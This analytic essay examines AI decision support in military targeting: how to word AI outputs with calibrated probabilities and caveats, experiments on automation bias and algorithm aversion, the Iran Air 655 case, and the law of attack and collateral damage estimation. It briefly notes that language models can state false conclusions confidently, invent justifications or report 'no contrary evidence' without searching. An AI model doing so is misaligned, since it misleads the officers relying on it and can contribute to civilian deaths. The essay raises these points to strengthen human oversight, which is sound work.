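| Quality of evidence | Analytic confidence, with the reason for it, and source ratings | Directive 203 and NATO's ratings |
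| Not searched | Databases, periods and places that the search left out | Inference from the Minab strike. Directive 203 requires only that analysts note gaps in knowledge |
| Contrary evidence | The best evidence against the conclusion, and other explanations | Directive 203 |
| What would change it | Things that would raise or lower the probability if someone saw them | Directive 203, which calls them indicators |
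| AI's part | Which steps software carried out, which version, and who has checked them | ICS 206-01 for open sources. Inference: every output needs it |

Ordinary software can fill in rows such as the time of an image, the databases searched and the model's version by copying them from its own logs. If a language model fills in those rows, it can write "no contrary evidence found" even when nobody has looked. A formatting tool could also insert "likely" and "moderate confidence" in all the right places and make a false report look as if it met Directive 203. Each row should therefore link to the record behind it.

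### "Military compound, 94%"

This invented output appears beside a yellow box on a map, and it fails almost every item on the list. It has no date or source, and it presents an inference as if the camera had recorded it. The word "military" also sounds like "military objective", which is a legal category.

The first step in wording the output is to check how often the model has been right at similar scores. Suppose the model gives a label a score of 94%. Analysts have checked 200 earlier labels from the same region with scores close to 94%, and confirmed 140 of them. The model was right 70% of the time, so the correct term is "likely". Converting the score directly would give "very likely", the term for 80% to 95%. If nobody has checked the model's record in this way, the output should give no probability and explain why.

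For urgent use, it could read:

> This is AI output that no analyst has checked yet. A satellite image from 06:40 today shows nine trucks in a walled compound. Military use is likely (55–80%), but the evidence is thin, with only one image and one phone record. The database listed a food warehouse here in March, which counts against military use. There has been no search for civilians or of aid groups' reports. A drone pass over the loading bay could change this assessment.

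This is a little over 50 words and takes about 15 seconds to read. The officer could open the full form from this short one for more detail.

| Item | Full form |
|---|---|
| Observed | Walled compound near the coast. Nine trucks in the yard, no markings visible. Two people at the gate. |
| Inferred | Armed forces use the compound. This depends on the layout, the type of truck and a phone linked to a missile supply unit. It assumes that the phone's user still works for the unit. |
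| Sources and dates | Satellite image, 06:40 today. Phone located here on two nights, 9 and 12 days ago. Property database, last March. |
| Probability | Likely (55–80%). The model score was 94%, but analysts confirmed only 140 of 200 similar labels in this region. The estimate does not yet take account of the phone record or the March entry. |
| Quality of evidence | Low confidence until an analyst reviews it. There is one image, and a single C3 report links the phone to the unit. |
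| Not searched | Images from before this week, analysts' notes in other systems, aid organisations' reports. Nobody has looked for civilians inside. |
| Contrary evidence | The March entry lists a food warehouse. A food distributor could use the same kind of truck, and the phone could belong to a customer. |
| What would change it | Food pallets at the loading bay would lower the probability. Armed guards or missile crates would raise it. |
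| AI's part | An image model (version and test date in the log) produced the label. A language model drafted this text. No analyst has checked either. |

The full form gives the officer several specific things to check, which "94%" did not. It is still not a case for an attack, because it contains nothing about what destroying the compound would achieve or what harm it would do.

In this form, the first line of the ship report would have given the manifest's entry, the second would have given the chatbot's conclusion that the item was for nuclear weapons, and the last would have shown that no one had checked that conclusion. An officer who read those lines would probably have asked to see the manifest before sending up aircraft.

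Issuing a short form first has a precedent. ODNI lets an agency issue an urgent product without full sourcing, for example in a crisis or a time-sensitive military operation, as long as the agency reissues it with the sources as soon as feasible and within 30 days. Thirty days is far too long when a boarding party is getting ready. The delay is also less necessary for an AI system than for a human author, because the system already holds the times, file names and search logs, and could supply most of the full form along with the short one.

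### The case against caveats

The simplest objection to caveats is that they slow people down. If the trucks are about to leave, a commander who stops to read about aid groups' reports may lose the target, and if the trucks carry missiles, those missiles may kill people tomorrow. ODNI lists timeliness among its standards, since analysis that arrives too late to act on is no use. But reading the short form takes only seconds. The longer delay comes when "no analyst check yet" prompts somebody to ask for a check. Sometimes that delay will do more harm than good, and the commander can weigh this only if they know the check is missing.

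People stop reading caveats that never change, which may have happened with the warnings before the Minab strike. If every output on the screen begins with "AI output", people will soon ignore the phrase, and the labelling policy in the Senate bill could easily have this result. ODNI tells analysts to avoid boilerplate when they explain how a judgement has changed since their last report. An AI output should likewise put whatever is unusual about the case, such as the food warehouse entry, where the officer will see it first. Experiments on whether people respond differently to such wording have produced mixed results.

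Caveats can also protect the people who write them and leave the people who have to decide worse off. After a disaster, a supplier can point to the twelve warnings its software printed under every label, and an analyst can point to having written that a depot "cannot be ruled out". ODNI addresses part of this by requiring analysts to make difficult judgements even when doing so raises their risk of being wrong. An AI output should likewise give a probability whenever tests support one. It should also leave out any caveat that nobody could act on. An officer can do nothing with "Results may be inaccurate", but staff who read "nobody has looked for civilians inside" can assign someone to look.

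Some shifting of blame is fair. An officer who reads that a site is unchecked and attacks anyway should answer for that choice. Blaming the officer is much less fair if they had 40 such outputs to clear in an hour and no analyst to call. The headquarters would have to fix that by providing more analysts or accepting fewer targets, because better wording cannot.

Layered display partly answers these objections. The officer sees the short form first, opens the full form with one click, and reaches the image, database entry or chat transcript with another. This keeps the first screen quick to read while giving the analyst and the legal adviser the detail they need. It also lets staff set a stricter rule for grave decisions, such as requiring a named analyst to open the original image before a site can go on a target list. The software can record who opened what, although people who know this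 may click without reading.

The weakness of layers is that busy people read only the first one, so the short form has to include whatever is most likely to change the decision. Choosing what to include takes judgement. The rewritten output includes the food warehouse but leaves out the unmarked trucks, and someone could reasonably argue for the reverse.

The layers are also available only while the output stays inside the software. Once an officer copies "military compound" onto a briefing slide, the links to them are lost. The reports to senior Israeli commanders that did not show whether a recommendation came from an algorithm had a similar gap. Putting the most important limits in the claim itself would help, because "possible military compound (AI label, unchecked)" is more likely to survive copying than a warning in the corner of the screen. But it might not have survived the second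 use of AI in the ship case, since a tool that rewrites text as a standard report can also remove the words in brackets. The report format would therefore need a field for AI's part in the work, and the system would have to block any report that left it blank.

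## How do people respond to AI advice and to warnings about it?

Careful wording helps only if it changes what readers do. Some officers will accept an output without reading past its first line. This is an example of automation bias, which means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy or the other evidence warrants. Others distrust software so much that they reject its advice even when they would do better to follow it, which is called algorithm aversion.

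Automation bias takes two forms. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, for example by approving an attack on a food warehouse because the software labelled it military. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because no alert came. The staff who reportedly expected Maven to flag stale records before the Minab strike seem to have made an error of omission.

Overreliance and aversion are opposite mistakes, but the same person can make both. Suppose an analyst reviews 100 detections made by software, of which 90 are right. The analyst accepts eight of the ten wrong ones and rejects 20 of the right ones. An order to trust the software more would probably lead the analyst to reject fewer right detections but accept more wrong ones, and an order to be more sceptical would do the reverse. The analyst needs a better way to tell right detections from wrong ones.

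In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) report from earlier research that time pressure makes automation bias more likely, while higher stakes make people more cautious about algorithms. An urgent decision to attack involves both time pressure and high stakes. People also tend to distrust a system after seeing it fail, even if it is normally reliable. Those who doubt their own ability rely on the system more, and may blame themselves for its mistakes and keep relying on it. An officer who knows more about trucks than radar signals could therefore reject good advice about trucks and accept bad advice about radar signals.

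### Why reliable software is harder to check

People may check software less carefully as it improves. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review of earlier experiments, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Someone who checks 20 outputs from a detector that is wrong once in every five will find about four mistakes, which is a good reason to keep checking. If the detector is wrong once in 500, the same person could check for days without finding a mistake.

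A better tool can still lead to fewer bad decisions. Out of 1,000 outputs, the weaker detector makes 200 mistakes, and a user who catches 90% of them lets 20 through. The stronger one makes two mistakes, so even a user who catches neither lets fewer through. But the commander could then no longer rely on human review to catch the remaining mistakes.

*From Reliability to Fit*, an article from the US Army War College, says that attention may wane when people only monitor displays, and that cognitive skills can decay until they are very hard to regain. French Admiral Pierre Vandier, who leads NATO's work to modernise its forces, told Defense One (2026) that users need to be able to critique what AI shows them. Defense One found little evidence that the Pentagon was acting on this concern.

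The reporter Katrina Manson described one such change to GZERO Media (2026). An Army artillery targeter was sceptical of the software at first but came round to it, and eventually found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared. He had little idea why the software had flagged them. This is one man's experience. He could not have known whether he was trusting the software too much, and nobody else can say without knowing how many of the targets were wrong.

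### Friend or enemy aircraft?

Horowitz and Kahn measured these tendencies in a 2022 experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an adversary's by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had 10 or 7 seconds to identify each of ten more aircraft, which were partly hidden.

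After each answer, a supposed teammate usually offered an identification, and participants could keep or change their answer. The researchers described the teammate as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained for the task or still being tested and trained. In one of the nine conditions, participants received no advice.

Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least AI background (a combination of knowledge, familiarity and experience) were slightly averse to its advice, people with a little background relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those with the most. Few participants had much technical knowledge, since only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. If the pattern also holds for soldiers, a short introductory course could lead sceptics to trust the software too much.

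In May 2025 the researchers gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main comparison covers the easier rounds, in which the visible features were enough to work out the right answer.

| Easier rounds with AI advice | West Point cadets | Matched public |
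|---|---|---|
| Total | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not change answer after correct AI advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

The percentages in the second row understate how common automation bias was, because about half the advice was correct and nobody can make this error when the advice is correct. When the researchers looked only at rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, the rate was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, so the cadets still made the error less than half as often.

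The last row is harder to interpret because it appears to include people who had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it. Kahn and colleagues treat the row as algorithm aversion and conclude that both groups were much more likely to reject correct advice than to follow wrong advice. Cadets received correct advice in roughly 258 rounds. Rejecting it in 229 of them would be a rejection rate of 89%, but these cadets had identified 77% of the aircraft correctly during practice without help, so many of the 229 were probably cases of agreement.

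Time pressure probably made people do worse in these rounds than in practice. If they did equally well, though, cadets started with a wrong answer in about 59 of the 258 rounds. They switched in 29, so by this rough estimate they rejected advice they needed about half the time. The same calculation for the public, who scored 52% in practice, gives a rejection rate of about 80%. The groups may therefore differ in aversion despite their nearly identical 45% figures.

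### Why "extensively tested" worked on the cadets

Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. Matched members of the public changed theirs at nearly the same rate under both descriptions, 11.7% and 11.4%. Whether the advice came from an AI or a person made little difference to the cadets.

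Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, because testing is a better reason to rely on an adviser than whether it is human. That is sensible in general, but in this experiment the adviser's description was unrelated to its accuracy. The researchers chose at random whether each piece of advice was correct, so even the "extensively tested" adviser was wrong about half the time, no better than guessing between the two possible answers.

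The cadets could not have known this. Their response suggests that officers who look for evidence of testing will use that evidence, and that a supplier's empty claim of testing could mislead them.

It is unclear why the cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public. They had more AI background, and more of them disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people, while more of the public agreed than disagreed. However, in a statistical model that included these factors, being at West Point predicted who followed wrong advice, but AI background and beliefs about AI did not. The difference could come from the training, the kind of person the academy admits, or how seriously cadets took a task set through their own course.

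There are other reasons for caution. The cadets were student volunteers in their early twenties (236 of the 529 invited), not experienced targeting officers. They took the survey three years after the public did, and ChatGPT had made AI far more familiar by then. The task was to match simple shapes, and no lives depended on the answers. It also tested only errors of commission, so it did not measure how cadets would behave if software failed to raise an alert.

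The result is still evidence against the idea that military people will simply obey a machine. But if cadets accept 8% of wrong advice in a calm survey, a headquarters that processes hundreds of outputs a day should expect to accept some wrong ones.

### How wording changes trust

People judge a language model's advice partly by how it sounds. CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* (2026) warns that these models can present false information confidently, invent justifications and make users more likely to accept a wrong recommendation. In *Why the most dangerous AI may be the one we trust*, the computing lecturer Thorne reports an experiment in which non-specialists could not tell a chatbot's convincing but wrong physics answers from real expertise.

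Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of wording in two linked experiments, reported in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They recruited 301 people in the United States through an online platform. Participants read an answer to a question from one of three language models, with an explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The questions were hard, and the models got between 50% and 63% of them right.

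In the first experiment, participants read the models' ordinary explanations and tended to overestimate how often the answers were right. They were also worse at separating right answers from wrong ones than the models' internal probabilities, which they were not shown. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers calculated these probabilities from the model's scores for the letters A to D. For short answers, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true".

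In the second experiment, the researchers varied how long the explanations were and how much doubt they expressed. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the wording matched the model's internal probability, with more doubt where that probability was low, people's estimates became more accurate and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

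This supports varying the wording from case to case rather than using a standing notice, as long as the model's probabilities are reliable. The finding on length raises a concern about the full version of an output, which has a row for every source and gap. An officer may be reassured by its length and miss the row that should worry them.

A 2014 study by David Budescu and colleagues examined how people in 24 countries read the probability phrases in climate reports. Readers took phrases such as "very likely" to mean probabilities closer to 50% than intended. Printing the numerical range beside the phrase reduced the gap.

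Some officials worry that numbers make an estimate look more certain than it is and encourage recklessness. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017), by Jeffrey Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser, tested this with national security professionals. Those who read numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions, and more interested in gathering further information, than those who read verbal ones. But when the professionals had to estimate probabilities themselves, using numbers made their overconfidence worse.

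Warnings may also work better in the first person. In 2024 Sunnie Kim, Vera Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and got more questions right, though they still accepted some wrong answers. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

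The lesson for military software may be to state the doubt directly and attach it to the answer. The software should not talk about itself in the first person, which could suggest a colleague with a sense of its own limits. "No analyst has checked this label" makes clear what is missing, although nobody appears to have tested that sentence on targeting staff. Of these wording experiments, only the one by Friedman and his colleagues used security professionals, and it concerned estimates from people rather than AI.

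### Fifteen thousand reasons to suspect a house

Wording cannot help much if the user has asked the wrong question. Andrew Moore, a former director of Google Cloud AI, became US Central Command's first adviser on AI in April 2023, according to CENTCOM's *U.S. Central Command Hires Former Google AI Cloud Director Dr. Andrew Moore* (2023). The Young Journalists Club, an Iranian news outlet, retold in Persian an example of this problem that he gave in an interview published on the night of the November 2026 midterm elections.

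In the example, a member of the armed forces becomes suspicious of a house in a civilian area and thinks a black pickup parked nearby may be connected with military activity. They ask an AI tool for evidence that this is true. Within seconds the tool returns 15,000 items that seem to support the suspicion, though the house may still be the wrong target. The Iranian outlet has an obvious interest in American targeting errors, but readers can check the reasoning in the example without relying on the outlet.

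The user in this story shows confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports an existing belief and give too little weight to evidence against it. This can happen even without hallucinations. The tool can do exactly what the user asked and return 15,000 accurate records, many of them perhaps copies of one report or repeated sightings of the same pickup.

Evidence supports a suspicion only if it is more likely to turn up when the suspicion is true than when it is false. Suppose the tool searches a year of images, phone records and reports, and would find at least 10,000 "supporting" items for 95% of the houses that fighters use and for 90% of ordinary houses. Finding that many items multiplies the odds that fighters use a house by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. If the chance was 20% before the search, it is about 21% afterwards.

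The user could find this out by running the same search on the house next door. If that search also returned 14,000 items, the number would no longer seem impressive.

Asking the tool for evidence against the suspicion should at least bring up records that the original request left out, such as a delivery firm's registration for the pickup. But a tool that can find 15,000 items that support a suspicion can probably find thousands against it, and the user may dismiss them. It would be more useful to ask for the few items that are much more likely under one explanation than the other, with the original source of each.

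No published experiment appears to have tested whether asking an AI tool for contrary evidence improves targeting decisions. The closest test is of analysis of competing hypotheses, a method that intelligence agencies already teach. Analysts list several explanations, compare every piece of evidence with each one and try to rule explanations out. David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami tested the method with British intelligence analysts in a study published in 2018. Analysts trained in it were better at judging which information was useful, but their final probabilities were slightly less accurate than those of colleagues without the training. Adjusting the analysts' probabilities to be mathematically consistent and averaging several analysts' judgements were much more effective at improving accuracy.

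That result is discouraging for the routine use of searches for contrary evidence, though the analysts worked on an artificial problem without AI. Moore seems to want more than a second search. The same Iranian article reports that he told Federal News Network in an October interview that AI's speed should give people more time for judgement. According to the article, he also stressed tracing the chain of evidence and assessing independent sources before a final decision.

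### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues use the case to illustrate the danger of algorithm aversion. In their account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

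The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, supports only part of that account. Aegis's tapes show that it correctly recorded an aircraft climbing steadily along a commercial air route and transmitting a transponder code consistent with a civilian flight. But according to the investigation, people on the ship, not Aegis, decided what the aircraft was.

A crew member reported a second code, of a kind military aircraft use. It probably came from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, an airport that civilian and military aircraft shared. From then on, crew members believed they were tracking an Iranian F-14 fighter. They reported it was descending towards the ship, although the data showed it climbing. The Vincennes was in a gunfight with Iranian boats at the time, and the captain had only minutes to decide.

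The investigators concluded that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of data may have played a major role. They called fitting the evidence to an expected story "scenario fulfillment", which is much closer to confirmation bias than to algorithm aversion. There is little sign that the crew distrusted Aegis, and those who reported a descent presumably thought they were passing on what it showed.

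The difference affects the remedy, because training the crew to trust the system more would not have helped people who believed they were already following it. A large arrow showing whether the aircraft was climbing or descending might have helped, as might a rule requiring someone else to read the altitude from the screen before the captain fired.

In 2003, three people also died in two accidents involving American Patriot missile batteries after crews relied on automation. Horowitz and Kahn describe a combination of human and machine failures in which an automated aid made an error and established practice favoured the automated settings. No general instruction to trust or distrust machines could have prevented both the Patriot accidents and the loss of Flight 655.

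### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Training has some experimental support. In 2000 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues reported a study in which people used an automated aid on a simulated flight task. Training focused on automation bias reduced how often people followed wrong advice (errors of commission), but not how often they missed problems when the aid gave no alert (errors of omission). This is a serious limit for targeting, where an out-of-date record may produce no alert.

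The West Point results are consistent with a benefit from training but can't establish one, because the researchers did not assign anyone to receive it. A direct test would train half of a group of officers and compare the two halves' decisions a few months later. It should also measure how often officers reject good advice, since a course made up mainly of examples of AI failures could reduce overreliance just by making them suspicious of all AI advice.

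Wood and Rebera (2026) argue in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that training should develop character and practical judgement as well as technical knowledge. In their hypothetical example, software flags an unarmed person as a threat for reasons no user could have predicted, but a reviewer sees from the footage that there is no weapon and stops the error from going further. Their argument is philosophical rather than experimental. The example works because the mistake is visible in the footage. Good judgement would help much less if the software had inferred the threat from phone records that the reviewer could not assess.

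Making people decide before they see the advice also has experimental support. In *To Trust or to Think*, published in 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this and two other ways of making people think before relying on an AI system. The 199 participants chose healthier ingredients for meals. Taken together, the three designs reduced overreliance on wrong advice more than showing explanations did. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most, which suggests that busy staff would look for ways around them.

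Everyone in the aircraft experiment also answered before seeing the advice. When software places a yellow box around a possible target, the user sees the machine's answer first. The cadets' 8% error rate might have been higher with such a display.

Requiring an independent judgement for every detection would remove most of the time savings that make the software attractive. Staff could instead require one only at an important step, such as adding a site to the target list. An analyst would look at the image and write down what the building seems to be before seeing the software's label. Staff would then know to look more closely where the analyst and the software disagreed.

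The evidence for required cross-checks is broader but less specific. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review of automation bias, which found that the most effective designs get users to engage critically with an output and verify it independently. To verify a label independently, users need evidence other than the record behind it.

Adding a second person is not enough either. In Skitka and Mosier's study, two-person crews were as likely as individuals to follow wrong advice and to miss problems the automation had not flagged. Each person may assume the other is checking. It would probably help to give the second person a separate source, such as a recent image, and to hide the first person's conclusion until both have finished.

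Explanations have the weakest record of these remedies, although people often ask for them first. Kahn and colleagues report that explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people with little AI background. Steyvers and colleagues found that extra length alone could raise confidence. An explanation is more useful when it gives the reader something to check. "The vehicles match a military pattern" only repeats the conclusion, but an analyst who reads "the label depends on the long roof rack on the third truck" can check that part of the image.

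None of these experiments measured how often trained targeting staff catch errors during a long shift. Armed forces could find out by adding false detections to exercises without telling participants which ones are false. Airports do something similar when they insert images of weapons into the X-rays that security staff examine. The exercise would also need correct detections that look doubtful, so that participants could not get a good score by rejecting everything.

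## Which parts of a decision to attack are questions of fact?

Some of the questions in a decision to attack are questions of fact, such as how many people sleep in a building. Others are about whether the facts fit a legal category, and a few are about how much one thing matters compared with another. Nobody could therefore write a complete answer key for such a decision, whereas the organisers of an exercise can score people on false detections because they know what each picture shows.

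In an invented case, staff believe that an enemy brigade has its command post in the basement of an office building in a town. A block of occupied flats stands eight metres away. An AI decision-support system has combined radio signals, vehicle movements and phone records, and estimates an 85% chance that the command post is there. For this example, we assume that the figure is well calibrated.

| Step | To observe or estimate | To classify under a rule | To weigh |
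|---|---|---|---|
| Military objective | Who uses the basement, and how soon the brigade would recover from losing it | Whether that use contributes effectively to military action, and whether the advantage is definite | Very little in a clear case |
| Civilian status | Who goes in and out, and what they do there | Whether each person is a civilian, and whether any civilian is taking a direct part in hostilities | How much doubt is too much |
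| Precautions | What each weapon would damage, when the flats are emptiest, which drones are free | Whether another check or a warning is feasible | How much military risk to accept in order to spare civilians |
| Proportionality | Expected civilian harm and expected military effect | Which harms and which advantages count | Whether the harm is excessive |

### Is the building a military objective?

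Under Article 52 of *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, an object can contribute to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use. A tank is military by nature. An office building is not, so its status depends on how it is used, and the staff have to find out who is in the basement and what they are doing. If a brigade headquarters is working there, almost any lawyer would call the building a military objective.

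Classification can be much harder, even when nobody disputes the facts. In 2000 a committee reported to the prosecutor of the ICTY, the United Nations tribunal for crimes in the former Yugoslavia, on NATO's 1999 bombing campaign. The committee thought that a broadcaster was a legitimate target if it was part of the military command network, but not if it only spread propaganda to keep up support for the war. Two lawyers could agree on how a television station was wired and what it broadcast, and still disagree about whether it was a military objective.

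The committee also found that a general label such as "government ministry" is not enough, because each target must meet both parts of the definition at the time of the attack. The same applies to a database entry that reads "command post", since the brigade may have left after the entry was made.

The second part of the definition, a definite military advantage, requires both an estimate and a classification. Staff might estimate that the brigade has a reserve command post that could take over in ten minutes. Software could help by comparing how quickly similar units recovered in the past. Whether ten minutes of confusion is a "definite" advantage depends on what the rule means, and more data on recovery times would not settle that.

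### How much doubt is too much?

An electrician enters the office building every morning with a toolbox. She is not a member of the armed forces, so she is a civilian, and she loses her protection from attack only while she takes a direct part in hostilities. *Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galić* (2003), the ICTY's trial judgment against a Bosnian Serb general whose forces besieged Sarajevo, describes direct participation as acts of war likely to cause actual harm to the enemy's personnel or equipment. Repairing the lift clearly does not qualify, but repairing the brigade's radios is a closer case, and lawyers could disagree about it even if they knew everything she did that day.

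The staff often do not know what someone is doing, and the Protocol has two rules for this. Under Article 50, if there is doubt whether a person is a civilian, the attacker must treat that person as one. Under Article 52, if there is doubt whether a normally civilian object is contributing to military action, the attacker must presume that it is not. Article 52 names places of worship, homes and schools only as examples, so offices could also be covered.

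Neither rule includes a percentage. The judges in the Galić case understood the rule on people to mean that a person may be attacked only if it is reasonable to believe, on the information available, that the person is a combatant. In a criminal trial, prosecutors have to prove that a reasonable person could not have believed this, so an attack made in doubt can be wrong without leading to a conviction. When Britain ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that the presumption about people applies only if substantial doubt remains after the commander has assessed the information. The Pentagon's revised presumption of protection also leaves commanders to judge how much information is enough.

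Is 85% enough? The percentage cannot settle the matter alone, because it also matters what the staff could still find out.

Suppose a drone pass would reveal antenna cables at 90% of real command posts and 10% of ordinary offices. If the drone finds cables, the probability that the building is a command post rises from 85% to 98%. If it finds none, which has a 22% chance of happening, the probability falls to 39%. A commander who attacks without the flight therefore has a roughly one in five chance of attacking a building they would have seriously doubted after another look. An estimate of 85% is a much better basis for a decision when every practical check has been made than when a drone is available and there is still an hour to use it.

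### What is feasible?

Article 57 requires attackers to verify a target as far as feasible. Britain and several other states take "feasible" to mean practicable or practically possible, given all the circumstances at the time, both humanitarian and military. Software can list which drones are available to check the target and how long each would take to arrive. If the only available drone is protecting a patrol, somebody has to decide whether the patrol or the people in the flats should bear the extra risk.

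The same article requires effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. An hour's warning would let most residents leave, but it would also let the brigade's officers leave. If the commander mainly aims to destroy the communications equipment, and it is too heavy to move in an hour, a warning would hardly hinder the attack, but if the aim is to kill the officers, a warning would defeat it. The staff can estimate these consequences, but they need to know the commander's aim before they can say whether circumstances permit a warning.

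When several military objectives offer a similar advantage, commanders must also choose the one that endangers civilians least. Suppose the brigade's radio traffic passes through a relay mast on a hill outside the town, and destroying the mast would cut communications for nine hours, compared with twelve for the command post. Whether nine hours is "similar" to twelve is a judgement. A planning tool that ranks targets only by hours of disruption would put the command post first and might not prompt commanders to make that judgement.

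These duties continue after an attack is approved, and the attacker may have to call it off. In April 1999 a NATO aircraft fired a guided bomb at a railway bridge in Serbia, and a passenger train came onto the bridge while the bomb was in flight. The crew then aimed a second bomb at the other end of the bridge and hit the train again. At least ten people died. The ICTY committee agreed that the bridge was a military objective and that nobody had targeted the train deliberately. Its members had the cockpit video and a detailed technical study of the timing, but they disagreed about whether the crew was reckless in dropping the second bomb. They still agreed not to recommend an investigation.

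### Collateral damage estimation

Armed forces already divide the work of estimating harm to civilians between calculation and judgement. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) required the heads of the major US commands to apply a standard method when evaluating an attack's proportionality. The current edition of that instruction dates from July 2024, according to the Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026).

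The method has five levels. Analysts begin with a simple check for civilian sites near the target, then consider the type of weapon, then the particular weapon and fuse, then finer details such as whether a wall would shield the neighbours. If civilians are still at risk after the fourth level, analysts estimate casualties at the fifth. They use tables of how many people normally occupy each type of building, and factors for how many of those people each type of weapon would harm.

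A simplified version of the calculation, counting only deaths, is:

expected deaths = floor area within the weapon's reach × people per square metre × share of them killed

Suppose the large bomb's effects would reach 1,000 square metres of the flats and the small bomb's would reach 300. The flats hold four people per 100 square metres at night and 1.5 by day. Either bomb would kill a quarter of the people it reaches.

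| Option | People within reach | Expected civilian deaths | Chance of destroying the command post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large bomb at night | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| Large bomb by day | 15 | 4 | 80% |
| Small bomb at night | 12 | 3 | 30% |
| Small bomb by day | 4 to 5 | 1 | 30% |

Software suits the work of estimating harm because the task is well defined and somebody can check the arithmetic. People can also do it by hand. Students on the five-day American course get 90 minutes for the practical exam if they use an electronic worksheet and 105 if they use a calculator. They need 80% to pass, so the exercises must have right answers. Instructors introduce the automated software after the exams and do not test students on it. No lesson in the syllabus is devoted to deciding whether the estimated harm would be excessive.

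Commanders decide whether to attack. A 2009 Pentagon briefing reduced the method for estimating collateral damage to five questions, the last being whether the harm would be excessive and whether the decision had to go to a higher level of command. The French joint doctrine centre, CICDE (2014), also presents its method as a decision-support tool, not a restrictive framework. According to the ICRC, some states have computerised their casualty estimates, and their commanders use the results as one source of information when assessing proportionality.

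The estimate leaves out several kinds of harm. Gillard (2018), in *Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities*, argues that injury to civilians includes disease and, in principle, can include mental harm, though this is hard to measure. Damage to civilian property and the natural environment also counts. Nor does an average show how the risk is spread. Four expected deaths could mean that about four people will almost certainly die, or that there is a 10% chance of the flats collapsing and killing 40. Some commanders would accept one of these risks but not the other.

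The count also depends on how the staff have classified the target. If they list a school as a barracks, the software has no basis for counting the people inside as civilians, and it may return a low estimate for an attack that would kill a hundred children.

### Why a low figure does not make an attack lawful

Many armed forces have required a more senior person to approve any attack expected to cause more than a set number of civilian casualties. This number is usually called a non-combatant casualty cut-off value. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, for example, American strikes expected to kill more than about 30 civilians required approval in Washington. Defense Daily reports that these values came into wider use in the campaign against Islamic State and that the Pentagon removed them from its doctrine in 2018. Commanders can still set approval levels in the rules for a particular operation.

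A cut-off value for expected civilian deaths determines who can approve an attack, but the attack must be lawful whether the estimate is above or below it. Suppose the cut-off is ten and the staff expect four civilian deaths, so the local commander can approve the attack without asking anyone. Four deaths may not be excessive if the basement holds the brigade's headquarters, but they surely would be if it holds two clerks and a store of spare uniforms. An attack expected to kill twelve civilians might still be lawful if the headquarters was directing an assault on a city. If the building has no military use, attacking it is unlawful even if the staff expect no deaths.

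The number of civilian deaths a military will accept is often a matter of policy. In Savage's *Q&A with the Pentagon about Battle Damage Assessments*, officials said the department's procedures for reducing civilian casualties were often much more restrictive than the law required. Policy can also become more permissive. Israel's military reportedly raised the number of civilian deaths it would accept for some targets in Gaza, which let more officers approve more strikes but did not change the legal meaning of "excessive".

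A commander below the limit still has to take precautions. If the small bomb could destroy the command post as reliably as the large one, Article 57 would require the small one, even if the limit were ten and the estimate for the large bomb were four. In practice, busy staff may treat "below ten" as the end of the inquiry. HCSS's *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025), a policy note from a Dutch research centre, treats the cut-off value as part of a longer trend of turning complex judgements into numbers, with AI decision-support systems as the next step. A limit is still useful because it makes a junior officer stop and ask. It works best when everyone understands that staying under it only gives permission to decide locally.

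### Why "excessive" has no formula

The Protocol does not define "excessive", and expected deaths and military advantage have no common unit. The ICTY committee said that nobody may bomb a refugee camp just because people there are knitting socks for soldiers, and that a farmer ploughing nearby does not make it unlawful to bomb an ammunition dump. Between these extremes, the committee listed questions that the rule leaves open, such as what to include in the totals, over what area and period to measure them, and how much danger commanders must accept for their own forces to spare civilians.

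The committee proposed using the relative values that a "reasonable military commander" would assign to military advantage and civilian injury. It expected a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander to assign different values, and commanders from different countries to disagree in close cases. But it thought that in many cases reasonable commanders would agree that the harm was clearly disproportionate. Wright reviewed commentaries, scholarship and court decisions and concluded that excessiveness cannot be defined. Wright also found that scholars disagree about whether the test depends on the commander's own view, an objective standard, or both.

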